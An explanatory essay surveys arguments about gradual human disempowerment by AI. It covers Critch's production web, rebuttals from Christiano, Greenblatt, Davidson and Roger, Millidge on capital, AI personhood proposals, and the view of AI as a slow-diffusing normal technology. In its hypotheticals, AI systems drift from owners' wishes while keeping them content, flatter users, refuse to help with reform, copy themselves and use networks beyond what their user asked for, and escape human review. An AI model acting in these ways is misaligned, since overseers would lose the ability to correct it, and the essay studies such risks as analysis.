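Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how companies might stop needing human customers in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many companies or AI systems hold power and none dominates. Critch and Russell retold the story with some changes in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI.

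The scenario begins with several technology companies selling management software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff by itself. Firms that don't use it fall behind, and it soon replaces managers at every level, sometimes including the chief executive.

The most automated firms make deals faster and negotiate more creatively than the rest. One of them develops an AI engineer that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the staff, who leave with generous payments. In the 2023 version, living standards rise in almost every country, and firms that insist on keeping human workers fail because they can't match their rivals' prices.

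Automated firms prefer to trade with each other because neither side then has to wait for a person. Eventually a group of them covers materials, construction, property, utilities and transport, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this group the production web. It could run without any outside supplier, although it still sells people many cheap goods.

By this stage, the boards no longer understand their own companies. In the 2021 version, the firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with few records to follow. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts offer little help because competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, who have more cheap goods than ever.

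By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, resources that people need but machines don't.

Humanity dies out in the 2021 version, but Critch and Russell leave open whether people can stop the production web. At best, shutting it down causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, people fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

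The early stages extend things firms already do, such as letting software negotiate with suppliers. The last stage needs much more explanation, because it isn't obvious why companies that people own would destroy what their owners need to live. Critch answers that the software learned its goals from successful business decisions, so it pursues things like production, profit and market share. Pursuing these benefits people only while companies need human workers or customers.

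Christiano objected that AI loyal to a company's shareholders would keep serving them, so Critch's story requires AI that fails to do what its owners want. But he shares the worry that people would eventually be unable to undo such changes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said this would happen because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose undoing them.

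### An outcome that doesn't depend on who acts

Critch wrote several versions of the story to show that its ending doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who carries out each step.

His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plans than to persuade that friend to leave the group.

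People lose control in every variant of the production web. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules and see their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. In the fastest variant, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency transform the economy in little more than a year.

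Critch compares competition to a control loop, like a thermostat that returns a room to the same temperature whichever window someone opens. If a company slows down to consult people, it loses business to faster rivals, and the economy as a whole keeps automating. One board could therefore make its AI perfectly obedient without changing the overall result. Critch wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure and helping companies and countries cooperate, as well as on making individual AI systems safe.

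Critch wrote all of the variants with the same ending, so they explain his claim but do not test it. Real industries provide better evidence, and they don't all behave the same way. Critch himself cites research showing that companies sometimes compete to be safer, and he notes that some robust processes protect people. He also supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI.

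The "flash crash" of 2010 is a small real-life case. As Critch and Russell describe it, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible. People reversed the damage, and regulators later required automatic pauses in trading a share when its price moves too sharply. The crash shows that automated firms can together cause harm that none of them intended, and that a rule binding all of them can limit it.

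### Two boards decide whether to keep their reviews

An invented example shows how competition could lead boards to give up control they would rather keep. Two rival companies each have an AI chief executive. Every month the human directors stop to examine its main decisions and correct any they dislike. Each board has to choose whether to keep these reviews. The numbers show how much each board values the result, taking into account both profit and control over the company:

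| | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps reviews** | 10 for each | 6 for the company, 12 for the rival |
| **Company drops reviews** | 12 for the company, 6 for the rival | 7 for each |

As with the two firms that delegated their purchasing, each board does better by dropping its reviews whatever its rival does. It gets 12 rather than 10 if the rival keeps its reviews, and 7 rather than 6 if the rival drops them. So both drop them and get 7, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

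The boards could escape this outcome with an enforced agreement. Suppose they sign a contract under which a board that drops its reviews pays a penalty of 3. If its rival keeps reviews, a board now gets 9 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If its rival drops reviews, the board gets 4 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. Keeping reviews is better in both cases, so both boards keep them.

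The penalty has to be large enough, or one company could end up under human review and the other without it. With a penalty of 1.5, a board still gets 10.5 if only it drops its reviews, so it is tempted to drop them. Its rival then does better by keeping its own reviews and getting 6, since dropping them would leave it with 5.5.

A law requiring reviews would have the same effect as a strong agreement, and both boards would have reason to support it. It would help much less if a foreign competitor could ignore it. Both companies would then face a rival that never stops for a review, as in Critch's variant where countries attract business with looser rules.

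The boards might also keep their reviews if the payoffs changed. Suppose better tools let directors complete a review in an hour instead of a week. If only one board dropped its reviews, it might then get 9 instead of 12, while the board that kept them might get 8 instead of 6. Each board would then do better by keeping its reviews whatever its rival did, so no contract or law would be needed.

The production web story thus assumes that human review remains costly and that slower companies lose business to faster ones. Both assumptions are more plausible in some industries than others. A few seconds can determine whether a share trade is profitable, but a mining company that waits years for a permit loses little by giving its board another week to decide.

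The story also assumes that no agreement to keep reviews would hold. Two companies that compete every year might cooperate without a contract, because a board that dropped its reviews would gain 2 in the first year and lose 3 in every later year once its rival did the same. This cooperation works only if each company can see whether the other still reviews its AI's decisions. It becomes much harder with hundreds of competitors, or if companies whose boards don't want reviews can enter the market.

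Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms somewhat like food and drugs, and requiring companies to report how they use computing power. They also want at least one institution to monitor how automated companies interact worldwide and whether people could still shut them down. A regulator that inspected one company at a time could miss a production web, since each company might look harmless by itself.

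These remedies work best if the boards regret losing control. In the example, both boards are worse off when they both drop their reviews. If that outcome gave each board 11 instead of 7, because the companies grew faster and the directors cared little about control, the boards would have no reason to want an agreement, and only the people harmed by the outcome would press for one.

Critch has since become more worried about this possibility. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), he calls the process "industrial dehumanization" and expects it to lead to human extinction because an increasingly powerful group of people will be content to let it happen. He estimates a 44% chance that it takes hold between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

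He now works on AI for healthcare, hoping to strengthen an industry that depends on living people and would lobby for policies that keep them alive. If such industries remained large and profitable, some of the most powerful companies in an automated economy would still lose money when people suffered.

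## The view that owners and aligned AI keep people secure

Critch's production web ends with companies destroying what their own shareholders need to live. Many researchers who take AI risk seriously don't believe this ending. They expect the people who own companies and run governments to notice that they are losing control, and to use loyal AI to keep it. These researchers worry more about AI deliberately seizing power, or a few people seizing it with AI's help.

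### Christiano's questions to Critch

Christiano challenged the story in the comments on Critch's 2021 essay. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate everything and reinvest most of what they earn, but argued that a company with loyal AI could do that too and then pass the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked Critch to identify the decision at which an AI chief executive that wants to serve its shareholders would stop doing so. If food or oxygen ran short, he argued, such an AI would work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity for its factories. If it saw the whole economy heading for disaster, it could explain this to the board.

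Critch replied that by then the board would have cancelled the meetings to keep up with its rivals, like the two boards that dropped their reviews. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The boards fail to agree on a way to stop this, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Critch treats loyalty as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what shareholders wanted, almost nothing would be left. This assumes that the errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.

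Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned. A loyal AI could work for years without a meeting and still hand over the money when its owners asked, so the owners would not have to choose between speed and control.

Christiano also argued that looking after people is only a small handicap in competition. Suppose one group reinvests 95% of its returns and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In the simplest model of compound growth, the share falls by only about a third, and the group ends up almost 7,000 times richer than it began.

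Critch thought the damage would come early, during a period of intense competition. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture focused only on efficiency gradually takes over, and the other society copies it to keep up. No single step is alarming enough to make their leaders negotiate. Christiano asked why people who want only power would beat people who want a good future and invest patiently to get it. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared goals cooperate more easily. Christiano replied that rival manufacturers in the United States and China don't give each other their trade secrets and that those that did would lose out, but the two never settled the question.

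Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, added that governments could step in where boards failed. A few major powers control a large part of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries when much less than human survival was at stake. Shulman expected their leaders to stop the competition, much as they have avoided nuclear war, if honest AI advisers told them it was about to kill everyone, including them. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

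Much of this dispute depends on how long an AI stays loyal without supervision. Boards lose nothing by letting it work fast if it can stay loyal for years. But if it needs frequent correction, as current models do, the owners lose some control with every cancelled meeting, and Critch's story becomes much more plausible.

### Whether self-interest is enough

The argument resumed in 2025 after Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. In long online discussions with them, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who both work on AI safety, made the main objections.

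Greenblatt's argument doesn't require people to cooperate. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their own power, so they will reject any arrangement that would take it away. They can ask an AI whether an arrangement would do that, and they will get a useful answer unless the AI deliberately misleads them. Greenblatt doesn't mind if people let AI make nearly all their decisions, because he thinks what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

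Roger named three conditions under which he expects people to stay in control:

- Developers who want to prevent their AI from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements can do so.
- No powerful society gives AI strong property rights before it is confident that AI shares human values.
- No country comes to see a war that could destroy humanity as worth fighting.

He didn't take these for granted, and thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against them. But he argued that if all three hold, owners and politicians will know what their AI is doing and can change it. He asked for a concrete story in which people starve while the state builds golden statues of AI gods, and no politician wins an election by promising to stop.

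One author replied that companies and governments already do a lot of harm without outright lies. A chief executive who notices her company doing harm can shut down a department, but that doesn't stop her competitors from causing the same harm. Politicians also leave some obviously bad policies in place because they would lose votes or party support by changing them. These are good reasons to expect harm, but they don't answer Roger's question about how the politicians themselves would lose power.

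A participant in the debate with Greenblatt proposed a simple model of the competition. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing, but insists that its human members stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would win and that its human members would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that if AI is reliably loyal, B's AI can pursue power just as hard as A's and let B's people decide later how to use that power. Keeping people alive would take few resources, since he estimated that feeding everyone requires about 1% of the world's output. B should therefore win about half the time.

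He then considered what happens if making AI loyal takes extra work. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and whoever finishes first takes everything. If B works on safety for a month, it wins only if it began more than a month ahead, a 2 in 6 chance. If the work succeeds half the time, B's people end up in control in 1 case in 6, down from 1 in 2.

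Greenblatt thinks B would have to give up a month only once, because loyal AI could then help keep its successors loyal. His opponents expect every new generation of AI to require more safety work. If they are right, B would have to give up another month each time, and its people would probably lose control eventually.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that a minority will still own companies. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. Governments could also tax the AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. One of the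 paper's authors replied that competition pushes down companies' earnings in the same way, yet some still earn more than their costs, invest the difference and grow very large.

Davidson also thinks society can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. *Position*, the paper that proposes a tax on AI use, disagrees and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Waiting is reasonable if better technology will make the problem easier to solve, but much riskier if governments are losing their motive to solve it.

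To test his view, Davidson tried to describe how everyone could lose power even if researchers know how to make AI loyal. In his story, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so developers stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Governments choose AI that justifies their race with other countries. When disaster approaches, nobody is using a system that would warn them.

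Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, and El and Zou's experiment gives it a little support, since training models to please an audience usually made them slightly less honest. He still considers it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that habit may carry over to answers they can't check. He guesses that everyone losing power despite loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

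### AI that serves institutions

Kulveit replies mainly that companies, ministries and armies will deploy most AI, whereas the objectors picture it working for individuals. These organisations will align AI with their own interests, which can differ from those of the people who run them. A chief executive or prime minister gets status and money in return for serving the organisation, and often has little freedom to change its course.

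He compares future owners to the British monarch. In the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in what customs officials collected and could spend the money. Their successor, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no influence over it. Shareholders might likewise remain owners in name but lose their power.

Other participants argued that the history of the English monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by prudent surrenders of power than like gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after watching revolutions in America and France.

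Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that the government's AI was serving the state at their expense, and change its goals. Kulveit expects problems whichever goals they choose. If the AI serves the state in general, ministers may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic is turning into a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to fight that. The second possibility supports Davidson's view that power is more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody.

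Kulveit also doubts that honest advice would be enough. He imagines an AI adviser that tells a citizen that people are losing influence and that the government needs massive reform. The adviser then refuses to help with the reform, because other AI systems aligned with the government are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead.

One of the paper's authors went further in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay about it, arguing that people might lose out even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI, though he was unsure. Suppose several small states are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent cleverer threats while the weaker states reject every complicated treaty for fear of a trap.

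He also offered an analogy in which a troop of monkeys lives in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have devoted human lawyers, but other people in the city work only for themselves and make money faster than the lawyers can. Governments and companies keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then the rent bankrupts them. The analogy works only if many AI systems, like those city dwellers, can make money for themselves or for institutions that don't answer to people. Greenblatt and Davidson think societies can prevent this.

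Personal AI could also widen the gaps between people. In the discussion of Kulveit's essay *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one contributor noted that rich people can afford smarter, faster and more numerous AI systems, and that reckless people will supervise theirs less. The people who pull ahead would then tend to be those who were already powerful and took the most risks.

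### Power in a few hands

If Greenblatt, Roger and Davidson are right, some people will stay in control, but most may not. Greenblatt wrote that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. A small group of shareholders, executives and officials would direct the AI, and everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill or on laws that the group still had to obey.

No one has to plan this outcome. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions through gradual change as well as a coup. She would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that no branch can easily overpower the others.

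*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of bargaining between a strong party and a weak one. If AI remains a tool, the strong party is the people who control it, and how everyone else fares depends heavily on how much those people care about them.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts catastrophe also has to explain how the powerful would cause harm and why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. People under an autocrat with oil money can fare well, as in Oman, or badly, as in Equatorial Guinea.

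If the economy grew enough, wealthy owners could make everyone else well off by giving away a small share of their wealth. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine supposes that American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world. Their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for that 1% to provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of 500,000 dollars. That would take almost 400 years at 3% annual growth, but only about eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

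Laine worries more about a permanent ruling class. People born outside it might live comfortably but have no realistic way to rise through talent or effort.

### Whether owning capital protects people

Davidson's argument about income assumes that people who own capital when AI takes over most work will keep it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Aristocrats therefore seemed ideally placed to profit from factories and railways, but within one or two centuries they had little or no importance.

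Millidge thinks the landowners lost their position partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land had been the main source of wealth, but factories brought much higher returns, and the landowners knew little about them. AI could similarly make today's offices, brands and patents less valuable than computing power or assets that don't exist yet.

An investor who tries to avoid this problem by buying index funds could still miss much of the growth in an economic revolution, because it comes from new companies and the funds mostly hold large established ones. Many new companies need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. A critic answered that AI systems would face at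 least the same restrictions, so the wealth would go to the people with access to such deals.

Owners also have trouble capturing all the value their capital creates. A landlord who has watched a field for decades knows what it yields and can charge the farmer almost all the surplus as rent. The same landlord can't tell how profitable a new factory on that field will be, so the industrialist pays an ordinary rent and keeps the rest of the profit. If AI agents can own things, they could build up their own capital this way, even in an economy where people owned everything at the start.

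Small losses of ownership add up if they continue. If the original owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of investment and newcomers take the other 1%, the owners have about half their original share after 69 rounds and about a tenth after 230. Millidge thinks that established owners in past revolutions probably kept less than half of the new value. If owners kept 50% of their share in each round, it would fall below 1% of the original after seven rounds.

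The owners may keep getting richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy doubles in each round and they keep 99% of their share each time, their wealth almost doubles too. Even if they keep only half their share, their wealth stays the same. Millidge expects most people to live much better than they do now for a long time, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

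Shareholders usually have much less control over a company than its managers, who know it better and can give it their full attention. AI managers would widen this gap because they would be faster, better informed and perhaps smarter than the owners. People could therefore lose practical control while still legally owning everything.

Readers of a later copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that many heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Others replied that this counts only the families that stayed rich. Nobles made up perhaps 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and far fewer people now live on inherited land. No one in the discussion had figures for what became of the typical noble family, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

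The other objection is stronger. Landowners had to rely on industrialists and workers with their own interests. If landowners with 60% of the capital had also had 60% of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them rich, they would have understood the new industries as well as anyone and would probably have kept most of their share. If AI is truly loyal, human owners will be in this position.

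Millidge's argument is therefore mainly a warning about AI that isn't fully loyal or that can own property. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own capital, since an owner can let AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profits.

Investment advice from a loyal AI does little for people with nothing to invest. *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, partly because they earn higher returns. The largest American university endowments, for example, earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. If AI gave everyone equally good advice, this advantage would disappear. But as *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* explains, everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so the existing distribution would stay almost fixed. A person with $1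 million would stay a thousand times richer than a person with $1,000.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano observes that who was rich a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. By contrast, he thinks there is a good chance that ownership shortly after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting effects.

Davidson suggests spreading ownership by having the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the yearly returns. People would then have an income without needing new transfers every year, but they would still depend on the state to protect their property. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In an automated economy nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position, so a plan like Davidson's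 would work only as long as governments respected it.

### Whether a smaller share is a harm

Some people accept that humanity's share of wealth and power will shrink but deny that this has to be bad. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in response to the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also uses the example of the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost rank as a class, but many profited individually from industry, and nearly everyone else became much better off. People could likewise grow richer by trading with AI systems that had different goals. If those systems have interests that matter morally, their gains should count as well.

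Another participant asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property and could live on it, as retired people live on savings and investments. The participant objected that AI systems would earn higher returns than people and eventually own everything. This is the leak Millidge described, and it would take a long time to matter if the difference in returns were small.

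Barnett expects the law to protect people during that time. He compares their position to that of any one citizen today, whom the rest of the country could easily overpower and rob, but who doesn't live in fear of this because the law protects her. His critic asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett's comparison is a little too reassuring, because the people who enforce the law today also need its protection, since any of them could be the weak party in the next case. Powerful AI systems might need a legal system among themselves but not one that includes people.

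*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* agrees that people would be safe if laws still bound the powerful after people lost their leverage. It also considers the argument that growth will make it cheap to support people. Cheap support helps only if people can fall back on what they already have when bargaining fails, and AI that outbids them for land, energy and materials would leave them with less to fall back on.

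The aristocrats were also safer than people might be in an automated economy. Industry made things they wanted to buy, and an aristocrat who lost his estate could still look for a job.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more willing to accept that AI will eventually take over. He regards advanced AI systems as humanity's descendants and points out that past generations also gave way to successors whose values they would have found strange. Few people think a medieval peasant should have been able to prevent the modern world. Anyone who accepts such changes in values from human descendants needs a reason to treat AI differently.

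One reason is that human children inherit much of their parents' nature, including the ability to suffer and to love, while AI might inherit a lot of human culture without having any experiences. In a story Davidson constructed to argue against his own view, people let AI systems spend more and more of the world's resources on things like paperclips, and tell themselves that they have no right to judge. If those systems have no experiences, people will have given up the future without anyone enjoying the result.

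Barnett makes a similar comparison with children. One reader asked whether he was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" People who adopt the winner's values will approve of any outcome. The reader thought it more important to ask whether AI would care about people, especially if people didn't seem to care about themselves. Hanson's argument is a good answer to those who want to freeze human values for ever, but it gives people alive today little assurance about how their successors will treat them.

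### Legal standing for AI agents

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give AI systems a legal reason to cooperate with people. Their 2024 proposal, as summarised in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), would give AI systems economic rights like those of corporations, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court. An AI system that can trade has less to gain from fighting, and it risks losing any property it owns. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further by proposing that an AI system have inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and of the computing power it needs. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would have reason to respect this arrangement, because it would also protect AI systems from one another.

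Legal standing could also help courts deal with harm caused by AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that network.

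Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. The A-corp can hold property and be sued. Its actions are legally valid only with its secure digital certificate, so courts can trace each one to the A-corp and its owners. The AI managers have reason to guard the certificate, because if they are careless they could lose the money and computing power they need for their own goals. A-corps that choose their managers badly would eventually go out of business.

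Courts may be unable to find an owner for some AI systems. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that keeps running for years after its owner dies. Maritime law lets claimants sue a ship directly and authorities seize it, and the paper suggests a similar kind of legal personhood for such AI systems.

These proposals could weaken the protections the optimists rely on. Davidson expects income to flow to people largely because AI won't own capital, and Roger's second condition rules out strong property rights for AI until people can trust it. Under the rights in *Against Coercion*, an AI system could save, invest and expand, which would open the leak Millidge describes. Millidge would instead prevent AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without people.

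A-corps avoid part of this problem because people own them. Davidson would also want a human to ultimately own any company run by AI, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. But Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to pursue the goals of their AI managers, which may differ from the owners' goals. The owners would have a legal claim to the profits, but the managers would have a reason to reinvest them and pay out as little as possible.

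## The view that adoption is slow and society pushes back

Greenblatt and Davidson expect owners to protect themselves in an economy where AI does nearly all the work. Other writers doubt that such an economy will arrive soon and expect workers, voters and regulators to change how it develops. The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

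"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over several decades, and think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. If they are right, its harms will probably resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

### Four stages with different speeds

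Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four stages, illustrated here with the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The limits in the last column come from a World Bank talk Narayanan gave about the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop language models that can operate software | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | A software company builds a purchasing agent | A capable model may be too unreliable for a product |
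| Adoption | The manufacturer's buyers start using the agent | People need time to learn to use it well and safely |
| Diffusion | Manufacturers reorganise around such agents, and the law adapts | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

A made-up example shows why they worry little about the speed of invention. Suppose the four stages take 1, 2, 5 and 12 years, or 20 in all. Making invention ten times faster saves less than a year. If AI also halves the 12 years companies take to reorganise, it saves six more. The overall pace therefore depends mostly on whether AI can speed up the later stages.

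Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will adopt AI quickly, partly because products improve through use, and use has to expand slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because, to avoid endangering people, they could introduce the cars to harder conditions only gradually.

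### How people would stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining great power than follow the many safety researchers who assume that very capable AI will become powerful and try to make sure it uses its power well. They point out that people already use machines for work that needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while keeping control of the system as a whole. They expect a growing part of most jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking it.

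In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the other two. Narayanan welcomes the resulting human bottleneck because people who still handle the steps between tasks can oversee the whole process.

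They also count on the law and professional norms to slow adoption. A doctor who lets a chatbot make a diagnosis can still be sued for malpractice and may break a professional code. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites American Medical Association surveys, now old, in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

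This view explains why people could keep control better than it explains why companies would do so under competition. The two boards in the earlier example both dropped their reviews, although each wanted to keep them. Liability can work like the penalty in their contract if courts reliably punish companies for their AI's mistakes. That is plausible when a patient dies, but much less so when an AI purchasing agent picks a slightly worse supplier, and market-driven scenarios consist largely of decisions like the agent's.

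Narayanan is closer to this concern than the essay's title suggests. In his World Bank talk, he told policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism" rather than superintelligence.

### What 2026 has changed

Some of their judgements about what AI can do quickly became outdated. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, and that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents. That September they still thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

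Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with coding. Narayanan himself wrote in September 2026 that AI produced nearly all the code at many companies.

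Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They have started a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Narayanan puts little weight on this result because he thinks AI may soon overcome the weaknesses it revealed.

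Their claims about diffusion have held up better. Software engineering has few regulatory barriers and some of the most capable AI, so a sudden transformation should have appeared there first. But companies still need engineers after handing nearly all the coding to AI. Narayanan says these companies release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is still unclear. He adds that other kinds of work may not follow the same pattern.

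Narayanan and Kapoor have always based their forecast on slow diffusion rather than slow progress in the models. In 2025 they told readers that disappointment with a new model, GPT-5, was a poor reason to agree with them. Most news about capabilities therefore can't count against their view, and only evidence about diffusion can really test it.

They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks a fully automated self-improvement loop could break the balance that keeps people in control, because nobody would be left between the tasks to oversee the process. He would regulate that loop directly, which he considers a better target than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

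### Where the delay comes from

Much of a company's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An experienced buyer may know which supplier always delivers late in August and which one will do a favour in an emergency. An AI agent may have to learn such things separately at each company, and companies may refuse to share the data.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) answers that developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. This could capture a lot of tacit knowledge, perhaps most of what a buyer does on a screen, but it would not remove the other causes of delay.

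Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more autonomy.

Liability makes companies cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Prospect magazine reports that hospital systems for predicting conditions like sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often fail in real use. Regulation can hold back even a technology that works. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it.

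Some of this delay protects people, but some only harms them. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They want institutions to change faster where old rules block benefits.

Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but companies did not replace the last human operator in the United States until the 1980s. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan uses this example to argue that inertia will probably slow AI outside a few sectors such as software. Customers also want reliable service, which helps established companies survive with older technology.

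Sixty years overstates the usual delay, since most operators could have lost their jobs long before the last one did. The case is also little reassurance about the final outcome, because automation was slow but eventually complete.

### How deeply firms use AI

Economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve in November 2026 that the pace of AI adoption depends more on firms than on the technology. They described AI use as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). In other words, many firms use AI, but few have rebuilt much of their work around it.

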